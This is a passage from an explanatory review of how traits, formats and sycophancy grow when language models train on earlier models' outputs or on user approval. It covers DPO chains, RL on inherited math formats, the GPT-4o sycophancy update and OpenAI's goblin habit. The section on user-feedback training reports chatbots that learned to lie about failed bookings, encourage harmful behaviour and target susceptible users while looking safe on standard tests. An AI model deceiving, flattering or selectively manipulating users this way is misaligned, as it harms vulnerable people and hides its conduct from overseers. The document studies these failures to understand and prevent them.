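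Chance could explain some of the trait growth seen with small datasets. Suppose 60% of a model's answers show a trait and each successor exactly copies the rate in its training sample. With 30 answers per cycle, sampling error typically moves the rate up or down by about 17 points over four cycles. With 1,000 answers, it moves the rate by about 3. Some of the small-sample chains would therefore exceed a 15-point threshold by chance, but almost none of the large-sample chains would. This estimate is rough because the judge scored how strong a trait was, not how often it appeared. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, trace research on chains of learners back to a similar idea in biology, the neutral theory of molecular evolution, in which chance alone can spread a gene variant.

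### Why continued preference training compounds

The DPO experiments represent users who always prefer the newest version of a chatbot. In each cycle after the first, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model's weights. The "bliss" and "lucky" traits grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew at all. The DPO tests did not include sycophancy.

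When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Carrying weights over between cycles was not enough by itself to produce growth. Qwen3 4B showed no significant amplification when it trained continuously on its own documents, and the results for hopelessness under SFT were about as erratic when training continued from the previous weights.

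A simplified example shows why the combination matters. Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 10% of its answers and the seed model in 18%. Each imitator starts at 10% and closes nine-tenths of the gap to its predecessor's rate. Preference training doubles the odds of the trait, whether it starts from the initial model or the latest one.

| Cycle | Imitation, restarted | Preference training, restarted | Preference training, continued |
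|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 31% |
| 2 | 17% | 18% | 47% |
| 3 | 16% | 18% | 64% |
| 4 | 15% | 18% | 78% |

The imitator falls slightly short of its predecessor's rate in every cycle, so the trait gradually declines. Restarted preference training repeats the same step from 10% each time, while continued training starts each step where the last one ended.

The DPO loss explains why the push does not weaken as the trait grows. For a single pair of answers, it is

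loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each cycle as the reference, so the expression in square brackets is zero when each cycle begins, however strongly the model already favors the trait. The loss then trains the model as if no earlier training had taken place. The setting β discourages movement away from the model at the start of the cycle but does not pull the model back toward the original.

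The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier. A developer who compared only recent versions could therefore produce the same drift, as long as each version had slightly more of the trait than the one before. Real users might stop preferring the newest model once a trait became extreme, and this experiment does not account for that.

In the example, a larger imitator might close 99% of the gap instead of 90%. It would then preserve more of the trait than a smaller one, which is a positive capacity effect, but it would still show the trait less often than the trait appears in its log. Under preference training, a larger model might take bigger or smaller steps, but Roe and colleagues ran DPO on only one model size.

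### Amplified traits and coherence

Amplifying a trait usually made the answers worse. Under SFT, the lucky model ended up repeating emojis, and hopeless models got stuck repeating apologies. Misaligned documents became short and repetitive. Roe and colleagues regard this decline in quality as a natural deterrent, because few developers would release such a model.

The deterrent is weaker under DPO, where coherence scores often stayed high and the clearest sign of damage was much shorter sentences. A measure of the number of plausible next tokens rose along with the lucky trait, so the model had not just settled on one stock answer. The measure fell again in the three runs where coherence dropped sharply.

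Sycophancy was also an exception. The amplified sycophantic answers repeated stock phrases of praise and endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. They remained fluent, so a developer who checked only for garbled text could miss them.

### Model size in the chains

Roe and colleagues do not report amplification rates by model size. Even if they did, 12 amplifying runs would be too few for a firm comparison. If the 270 runs were divided equally among the four models, each would have about three amplifying runs. If two sizes had the same true rate and six amplifying runs between them, those runs would split five to one by chance about one time in five.

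The SFT results show no obvious difference between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. In each model, hopelessness grew strongly at three seed dataset sizes and sycophancy at two. The initial models also had similar sycophancy scores, about 23 and 20. But Qwen and Llama differ in much more than size, and they didn't learn from the same examples because the researchers chose seed datasets separately for each model.

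Chains also make it hard to compare models of different sizes on the same log, because after the seed cycle each model learns from text generated by a model of its own size. To measure a capacity effect, researchers could train models of several sizes on the log from one chain at each cycle. All the chains used LoRA with a rank of 16, so such a test would also need to vary how much of each model can change.

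### Iterated learning and the model's prior

Cognitive scientists call this kind of chain iterated learning and use it to study how languages and customs change as people pass them on. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to language models and proved that, under certain assumptions, iteration amplifies a bias the learners already have.

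Each learner starts with the same prior, *P*₀(*h*), which is the probability it gives to a hypothesis *h* before seeing any data. A hypothesis could be a style of answering. After reading its predecessor's outputs, the learner updates by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*h* | data) ∝ *P*(data | *h*) × *P*₀(*h*)

Each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis and writes data for the next learner. Ren and colleagues proved that a long enough chain of such learners settles on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If a filter removes unsuitable hypotheses along the way, the chain settles on a peak among those that remain.

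Suppose a language model can have one of two styles, a warm one that flatters in 70% of answers or a plain one that flatters in 30%. Every learner gives the warm style a prior probability of 60% and reads two of its predecessor's answers. It chooses the plain style only if both answers are candid. A plain predecessor then has a warm successor 51% of the time, and a warm predecessor has a plain successor 9% of the time. In the long run, 85% of the learners are warm, whichever style came first.

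If each learner instead picked a style at random according to its updated probabilities, 60% of learners would choose the warm style in the long run. Chazelle and Wang describe such a chain as a Gibbs sampler, a procedure that samples each possibility in proportion to its probability. As with the image classifiers, amplification comes from always choosing the most likely option.

The theorem is compatible with the decay that Roe and colleagues observed, because the bias that grows is the initial model's own. Both initial SFT models scored below 5 on hopelessness, so their priors were strongly biased against it. A chain that restarts from the same model should gradually lose such a trait. By the same reasoning, a habit that the initial model already tends toward could grow even if no one deliberately introduced it.

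Ren and colleagues asked a language model to invent acronyms from the examples in its prompt, then used its output as the next examples. The model favored acronyms that spell common words, and repeating the process amplified this preference. In one setting, the share of such acronyms rose from 20% (4 of the first 20 examples) to 94% by the end. When a filter passed on only acronyms that did not spell common words, the final share was 25%. Passing on more data also slows the amplification, but *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that even 50,000 passages per generation do not stop it.

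They also tested the idea by training Llama 2 7B with several rounds of DPO. Another model ranked its answers by helpfulness, and the answers kept getting longer, until they were much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth while keeping the answers helpful. The weights carried over between rounds, so the result also fits Roe and colleagues' explanation for DPO.

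The theory makes no prediction about a larger successor. Ren and colleagues note that training a stronger model on a weaker one's data does not strictly fit their assumptions, because the two models start with different knowledge. Research on people has not settled what happens when learners have different biases either, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

### Political bias in GPT-2

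An earlier experiment found that political bias grew steadily when each model was trained to imitate the previous model's output. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic article based on each original, and the next model trained on the synthetic articles. A separate classifier judged each article's political leaning.

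GPT-2 wrote few left-leaning articles even before this training, with 46.8% classified as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. After fine-tuning on the balanced articles, 53.7% were right-leaning. The share reached 67.6% by the sixth generation trained on synthetic text, then leveled off. This looks like amplification of a bias the model already had. Wang and colleagues probably contributed to it by generating text deterministically, which Taori and Hashimoto found amplifies patterns more than sampling does.

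Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9% in the tenth generation, and keeping all earlier data reduced it to 42.7%. In a second experiment, which began with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, even with some real articles in every round. Because the original data was 100% centrist, this rise brought the model closer to reproducing that data, and the retained articles would have contributed to the rise. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count it as amplification.

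The political labels also become harder to interpret as the text deteriorates. By the tenth generation of the main experiment, the articles were largely incoherent, an example of model collapse. Wang and colleagues argue that bias and collapse have separate causes. Their evidence is that changes in 3,243 of GPT-2's neurons correlated with changes in bias and 1,033 with changes in quality, but only 389 with both, close to the 364 expected if the two sets were unrelated. However, testing 9,216 neurons at the 5% level would produce about 460 false positives per set by chance, so the neuron counts are weak evidence about causes.

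Wang and colleagues used only GPT-2 and left the effect of model size to future work. They also did not test a version trained repeatedly on human articles alone. Proskurina and colleagues included such a control in their biography experiment, which helps separate the effect of synthetic text from that of extra training.

### Creature metaphors in the GPT-5 series

Commercial models can also pass on a habit that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's GPT-5 models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

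OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage the personality was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem.

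The reward favored creature words only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training their use increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI then reused some model outputs as SFT examples, which could teach the habit again through imitation. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data.

OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy but used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding app. Engadget reported that the instruction barred the model from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

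The rise from one release to the next does not show a capacity effect, because OpenAI's account gives no model sizes and the rewards, training examples and available personalities also changed. If one model's SFT data mentioned goblins twice as often as its predecessor's, the model could mention them twice as often just by reproducing that data. The drop in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality also shows that the overall rate can change while model size stays the same.

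The rate also depends on what people ask. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to elicit goblins from GPT models with simple one-message prompts, although the habit did appear in traffic on the comparison site LM Arena.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites studies in which newer models show stronger biases, and concludes that biases compound as each generation's outputs influence the next. Comparisons between releases cannot separate this effect from the effects of changes in model size, rewards or training data.

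OpenAI responded by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of its training data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on how today's models may shape later ones, suggests that developers can probably train away narrow, noticeable habits but may struggle to change more abstract attitudes quickly. Searching for "goblin" finds most of the offending examples, but no similar list of words would find flattery.

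## Reinforcement learning on models that learned several earlier models' styles

OpenAI's reward for its Nerdy personality favored creature words directly. Reinforcement learning can also spread a habit that isn't directly rewarded, if it tends to accompany answers that are. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on math solutions written by three earlier models, then rewarded only correct answers. One earlier model's format usually came to dominate the new model's answers, and which format did so depended on the new model's size.

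### Three recognizable formats

The three datasets serve as the log, and each has a format that a simple search can detect.

| Dataset | Written by | Solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | GPT-3.5 | 12.3 million | A Python function with a fixed name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | Mixtral-8x7B | 1.8 million | Code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 million | Natural language |

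Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mixtures of these solutions and general mathematical text, so they knew all the training data, which is rarely possible with commercial models. They counted any answer without either kind of code as natural language, so that category may include text unlike Llama's.

The models then trained on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. An answer received a reward of 1 if its final number was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its format.

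### How success rates change the mix of styles

Suppose a model writes 30% of its solutions in style A, which is right 60% of the time, and 70% in style B, which is right 30% of the time. Out of 100 solutions, 18 in style A and 21 in style B are correct. If the model trains only on the correct ones and learns to match their proportions, style A's share rises to 18/39, or 46%. In general,

new share = old share × style's success rate / average success rate.

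Style A succeeds twice as often as style B, so its odds double in every round:

| Round | Style A's share |
|---|---|
| Start | 30% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 93% |

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* that the odds double like this in a simplified model. Its long answers are always right, and its short answers are guesses that are right half the time, so one round raises the share of long answers from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). They saw a similar shift in Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning it on math solutions, only 5% of which included reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly made its answers longer and raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on solutions that all included reasoning.

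The example assumes that each style's success rate stays fixed. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) found some support for this in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. They sorted models' solutions to arithmetic and harder math problems into patterns. After reinforcement learning, the models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rates of individual patterns sometimes barely changed.

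### Which format took over in the small model

The 150-million-parameter model that had learned from all three datasets switched almost entirely to GPT-3.5's format within the first epoch of reinforcement learning (one pass through the practice questions). Its accuracy also improved most during this period.

Reinforcement learning did not always amplify the format that was most common at the start. In one run, Zhao and colleagues pretrained the small model on GPT-3.5's solutions and four copies of Mixtral's. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of the model's answers used Mixtral's format and 28% used GPT-3.5's, but GPT-3.5's format again became dominant within an epoch. GPT-3.5 had written about 63% of the solutions in the pretraining mixture, so its format was rarer in the pretrained model's answers than in the data. Reinforcement learning then raised it well above its share of the data.

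The model did not always converge on the most accurate format either. With eight copies of Mixtral's solutions instead of four, it started with a similar mix of formats, and GPT-3.5's was still more accurate. This time the model converged on Mixtral's format and ended up less accurate than in the run with four copies. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning, although in most of their runs the model converged on the more accurate format.

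The theory of Chen and colleagues suggests how reinforcement learning can favor a less accurate style. PPO is a policy-gradient method. In the simplest such method, the push toward a style is its share of the model's answers multiplied by the gap between its success rate and the model's average. Suppose a style with a 28% share is right 45% of the time, one with a 62% share is right 42% of the time, and all other answers are wrong. The average is then 38.6%, and the more common style gets a stronger push (0.62 × 3.4 = 2.1) than the more accurate one (0.28 × 6.4 = 1.8).

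Chen and colleagues proved that the best style eventually wins in their model, but this can take extremely long if that style starts out rare. Initial shares alone cannot explain the failed run, because the successful run started with similar shares. The extra copies may have narrowed the gap in accuracy enough to change the outcome.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A coefficient β sets its strength. If success rates are fixed, Chen and colleagues show that the ideal result of training gives each style a share proportional to

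starting share × exp(success rate / β).

For the earlier example, with styles that are right 60% and 30% of the time, this gives:

| β | Style A's final share (30% at the start) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

A weak penalty therefore barely limits the takeover. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result, that no fixed KL penalty can keep several strategies in use if the best one's reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

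Zhao and colleagues normally used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and removing the penalty made little difference. Raising the coefficient to 0.01 left some natural-language answers alongside GPT-3.5's format, with about the same final accuracy. The formula would predict an almost complete takeover at either setting, so these answers may have remained because training stopped short of the ideal result, or because both formats worked on some questions. The higher penalty did not prevent a takeover with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

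The small model also lost some of its variety under the weaker penalty. Zhao and colleagues measured pass@64, the share of questions for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training, even though the model's first answers had become more accurate, but it stayed stable under the stronger penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise found that variety keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy.

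However, a model can lose a format without solving fewer problems. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, pass@64 on a set of harder competition problems rose from 25.1% to 38.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets.

Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which collects a model's correct answers and fine-tunes on them. Each round restarted from the original pretrained model, and the preferred format became only slightly more common. Restarting also prevented most of the increase when Roe and colleagues repeated preference training over several cycles.

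### A different winner in the larger model

Zhao and colleagues trained models of both sizes with the same pretraining mixtures and reinforcement learning. Each model came to produce one format more often than the others, but the larger model's format was different from the small model's.

| Solutions in pretraining | 150 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama | GPT-3.5-style code | Natural language |
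| GPT-3.5 and Llama | GPT-3.5-style code | Natural language |
| GPT-3.5 and four copies of Mixtral | GPT-3.5-style code | Mixtral-style code |

They suggest that the larger model was better at solving problems in natural language, while the small one relied on simpler, more predictable code. But before reinforcement learning, GPT-3.5's format was more accurate than natural language in the larger model too, and natural language was the rarest format in its answers with all three datasets. The reweighting rule would therefore have predicted the wrong winner. Perhaps the larger model's natural-language solutions improved faster during training, which a rule with fixed success rates cannot capture.

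Model size changed which inherited style reinforcement learning amplified, but the study does not show that the larger model amplified inherited styles more overall. With the mixture of all three datasets, greater capacity strongly reduced the amplification of GPT-3.5-style code and strongly increased that of natural language, so measuring only one format would have missed the opposite effect in the other.

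The size of the amplification also depends on how common the format a model ends up preferring was in the data. GPT-3.5 wrote about 44% of the solutions in that mixture and Llama about 50%. If each model had used its preferred format every time, the small one would have amplified GPT-3.5's format by 56 percentage points and the larger one Llama's by 50. That difference would come from the sizes of the datasets rather than the models. These baselines are rough, because Mixtral's and Llama's datasets also cover competition problems, while the test used only grade-school ones.

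The experiment compares only two model sizes, so it cannot show whether the preference shifts gradually or flips at some point, or whether it would change again in a still larger model. The styles are also formats for math solutions rather than ways of influencing users. A format could earn more reward only by producing more correct answers, whereas a flattering style can raise user ratings even if the answers are no more correct.

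### Choosing a style or filtering out mistakes

Theories differ on how far a takeover should go, which suggests another way capacity could matter. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a model that can adjust the probability of every individual answer. With a very weak KL penalty, the ideal result is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. In the example with styles A and B, style A's share would then stop at 46%, its share of the starting model's correct answers. Chen and colleagues predict a share close to 100% because their model cannot remove mistakes within a style and can get more answers right only by choosing the better style more often.

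Dymetman argues that real models usually cannot match the filtered distribution exactly, and that weakening the penalty then pushes them toward a few safe answers. A larger model might come closer to that distribution and so keep more of the inherited styles, even though it has more capacity to specialize. Dymetman shows this collapse onto a few answers in a toy model but does not test whether it is weaker in larger models.

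d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, provide related evidence from problems with several correct solutions, such as coloring a graph. They measured how often two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions. In a model with 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning reduced this variety in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Python problems, it had been able to solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one training method it could do so for as few as 22. Models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern, though the 1-billion-parameter model came from a different developer. Model size did not reliably predict variety in models before this training.

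d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the narrowing to feedback between sampling and training. A solution that is slightly more common appears in more of the model's attempts, so it earns more rewards and becomes more common still. The policy-gradient example works the same way. If two styles are equally successful and above average, but one is twice as common, it gets twice the push. A style can therefore take over without being any better than its rival.

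A model can become more accurate without this narrowing. When d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one correct example of each solution the model found and trained on all of them equally, both accuracy and variety improved on average at all three model sizes. A KL penalty could preserve similar variety, but on average it made the model less accurate.

### Matching styles to questions

A model trained with reinforcement learning can also keep several styles and learn when to use each. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B two ways to solve problems in an unfamiliar number system. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order and suits finding the result, while backward reasoning undoes them from the end and suits finding the starting number. At first the model chose between the two at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems,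 it used the suitable method for each type, and its accuracy on these problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%.

Models that had learned only forward reasoning improved only slightly, from 57.0% to 58.3%, because they had no second method to use. Models that had learned only backward reasoning improved from 24.5% to 50.8% by getting better at the problems that suited that method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge during reinforcement learning.

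When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model went from using it half the time to using it about 90% of the time. The model had only learned to match its method to the problem, but measured by overall rate, forward reasoning was strongly amplified. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one format may have been the best choice for nearly every grade-school question, leaving little reason to keep another. This is another reason to measure a habit separately for each kind of question, as well as for each group of users.

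### What the starting model must already contain

The effect of reinforcement learning on variety also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training the same partly pretrained model. Fine-tuning on example solutions greatly increased the share of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts, and subsequent reinforcement learning slightly reduced that share. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning raised both that share and the accuracy of single attempts. Zhao and colleagues also skipped fine-tuning, but their pretraining data already contained millions of example solutions.

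A habit must appear at least occasionally before a reward can reinforce it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters to perform two operations on strings of digits, but not to combine them. Two of the models never solved a combined problem, and reinforcement learning did not help them. One of these, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 6.4% of new combined problems after seeing 100 examples, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45.2%.

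Before reinforcement learning, the third model, Gemma-3-1B, also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each, yet the training raised its success rate to 47.6%. Qu later found that the starting model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. A test of the starting model can therefore miss a behavior that reinforcement learning will make common, and it could miss an inherited habit just as easily.

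## Language models trained on user approval

The math experiments in the last section rewarded only correct answers, so flattery could not increase the reward. User ratings, however, can reward flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to lie about bookings, encourage drug use and endorse extreme political views. They had done little of this before training, so most of the behavior came from what the simulated users rewarded rather than from an inherited habit.

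### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters and existing safety training. They placed it in four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as stealing or taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
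| Booking | Hearing that a booking had succeeded | To hide a failed booking or talk the user out of making one |
| Advice | Enjoying a risky activity they had been unsure about | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which resembles DPO but needs only single responses marked good or bad. This suits user feedback because people usually rate one reply at a time. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

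Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy subjects, 100% of replies were eventually harmful. In the political setting, sycophancy was already high at the start, and the reward increased it further.

The ranking may help explain how a safety-trained model changed so quickly. Even when no reply is clearly harmful, a slightly more indulgent one can rank in the top sixteenth. The next round then starts from a slightly more indulgent model. Roe and colleagues saw similar compounding when preference training continued from the latest model's weights.

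Parts of the simulation are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always fails, and users who try the risky activity always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behavior can emerge and do not estimate how often it would occur with real users.

### Users who are easy to manipulate

In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Notes in the chatbot's memory described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

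A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate harmful encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 7.94 |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 8.02 |

A model that cannot tell users apart gets the most approval by advising everyone honestly, but one that can recognize susceptible users gets slightly more by giving them harmful encouragement. If a larger model gains this ability, greater capacity raises the rate of harmful encouragement by only 2 percentage points across all users but by 100 points among susceptible ones.

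The chatbot needed very little information to identify its targets. When the groups differed only in favorite color, it learned to encourage users who liked red and to treat those who preferred blue normally. In another test, half the users were susceptible and both groups opened their conversations identically, so only their later messages could distinguish them. The trained chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. When the cues were subtle, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

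### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

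The filter missed much of this subtler steering. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce such conversations from the borderline examples that remained. A company that deletes the worst replies from a log may therefore leave enough milder ones for a model to learn the same behavior.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also detected little of this behavior. Scores often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy replies much safer.

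To check whether their results depended on one model, Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behavior increased significantly at every size, so greater capacity did not prevent it. They draw no conclusion about a trend across sizes, and their comparison could not support a firm one, because they tuned the training settings less thoroughly for Gemma than for Llama and each model learned from its own conversations instead of a shared log.

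### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' ratings may have had a similar effect on GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, an update it withdrew in April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

The new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes. Others were meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

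Adding a new signal can reverse the direction of training even if the original signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. The candid reply scores 0.4 points higher overall when the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher when that weight falls to 60%.

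OpenAI's test results before launch were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat behavior problems like this one as reasons to block a launch.

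OpenAI's account contains no information about the effect of model size. OpenAI gives no parameter counts and describes the update as new post-training. It also reports no rate of sycophancy before or after the update, so the account does not show how far the model departed from its training data. OpenAI tested the changes separately before combining them but reports no sycophancy result for any single change, so readers cannot tell from the account how much of the shift came from user ratings.

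### How optimization enlarges a small preference

A slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit if training pursues it hard enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed this for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let *k* be the strength of optimization, so that a larger *k* means a weaker penalty. If all replies that agree with a user's false claim earn one reward and all replies that correct it earn another, the last section's formula for the ideal result of training becomes

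new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(*k* × reward gap),

where the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

Developers usually estimate rewards from people's choices between pairs of replies. In the standard model of such choices, the reward gap equals the log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply. If people choose it 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The effect on two starting models, one that agrees with false claims 30% of the time and one that does so 1% of the time, would then be:

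| Strength *k* | Starts at 30% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes. A larger model with more knowledge could benefit from this protection, but the last column shows that it weakens as optimization gets stronger.

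When rewards vary within each group of replies, sycophancy increases if agreeing replies are more common among the starting model's highest-reward replies than among its replies overall. This is not guaranteed even if people prefer the agreeing reply in most comparisons. For example, people might choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons but only 5% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because that reply endorses something dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are about −0.11, so correcting the user has a higher average reward.

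To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward models favored agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the prompt.

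A developer could prevent the increase by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the gap and leave each model at its starting rate. But agreement is hard to detect reliably, because a reply can endorse a claim by omission, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Separating the reward from the log

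The habits that users reward can differ from those that are common in a log. A developer can correct a rewarded habit by changing the reward, but has to change the training examples to correct a habit that is common in the log and unrewarded.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people's recorded preferences favor agreement only slightly. They examined three datasets in which people compared replies from language models: HH-RLHF, with choices by paid workers; Chatbot Arena, with votes by users of a public website; and Community Alignment, with choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded how agreeable each reply was.

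| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The first two figures are a little higher than the 55% in the example above, so strong optimization could in principle turn even these mild preferences into a strong habit of agreeing. However, the percentages include many cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

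For false claims about moral or personal matters, the results depended heavily on who was choosing between the replies. In Chatbot Arena, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, people chose the less agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points. A company's own users could resemble any of these groups.

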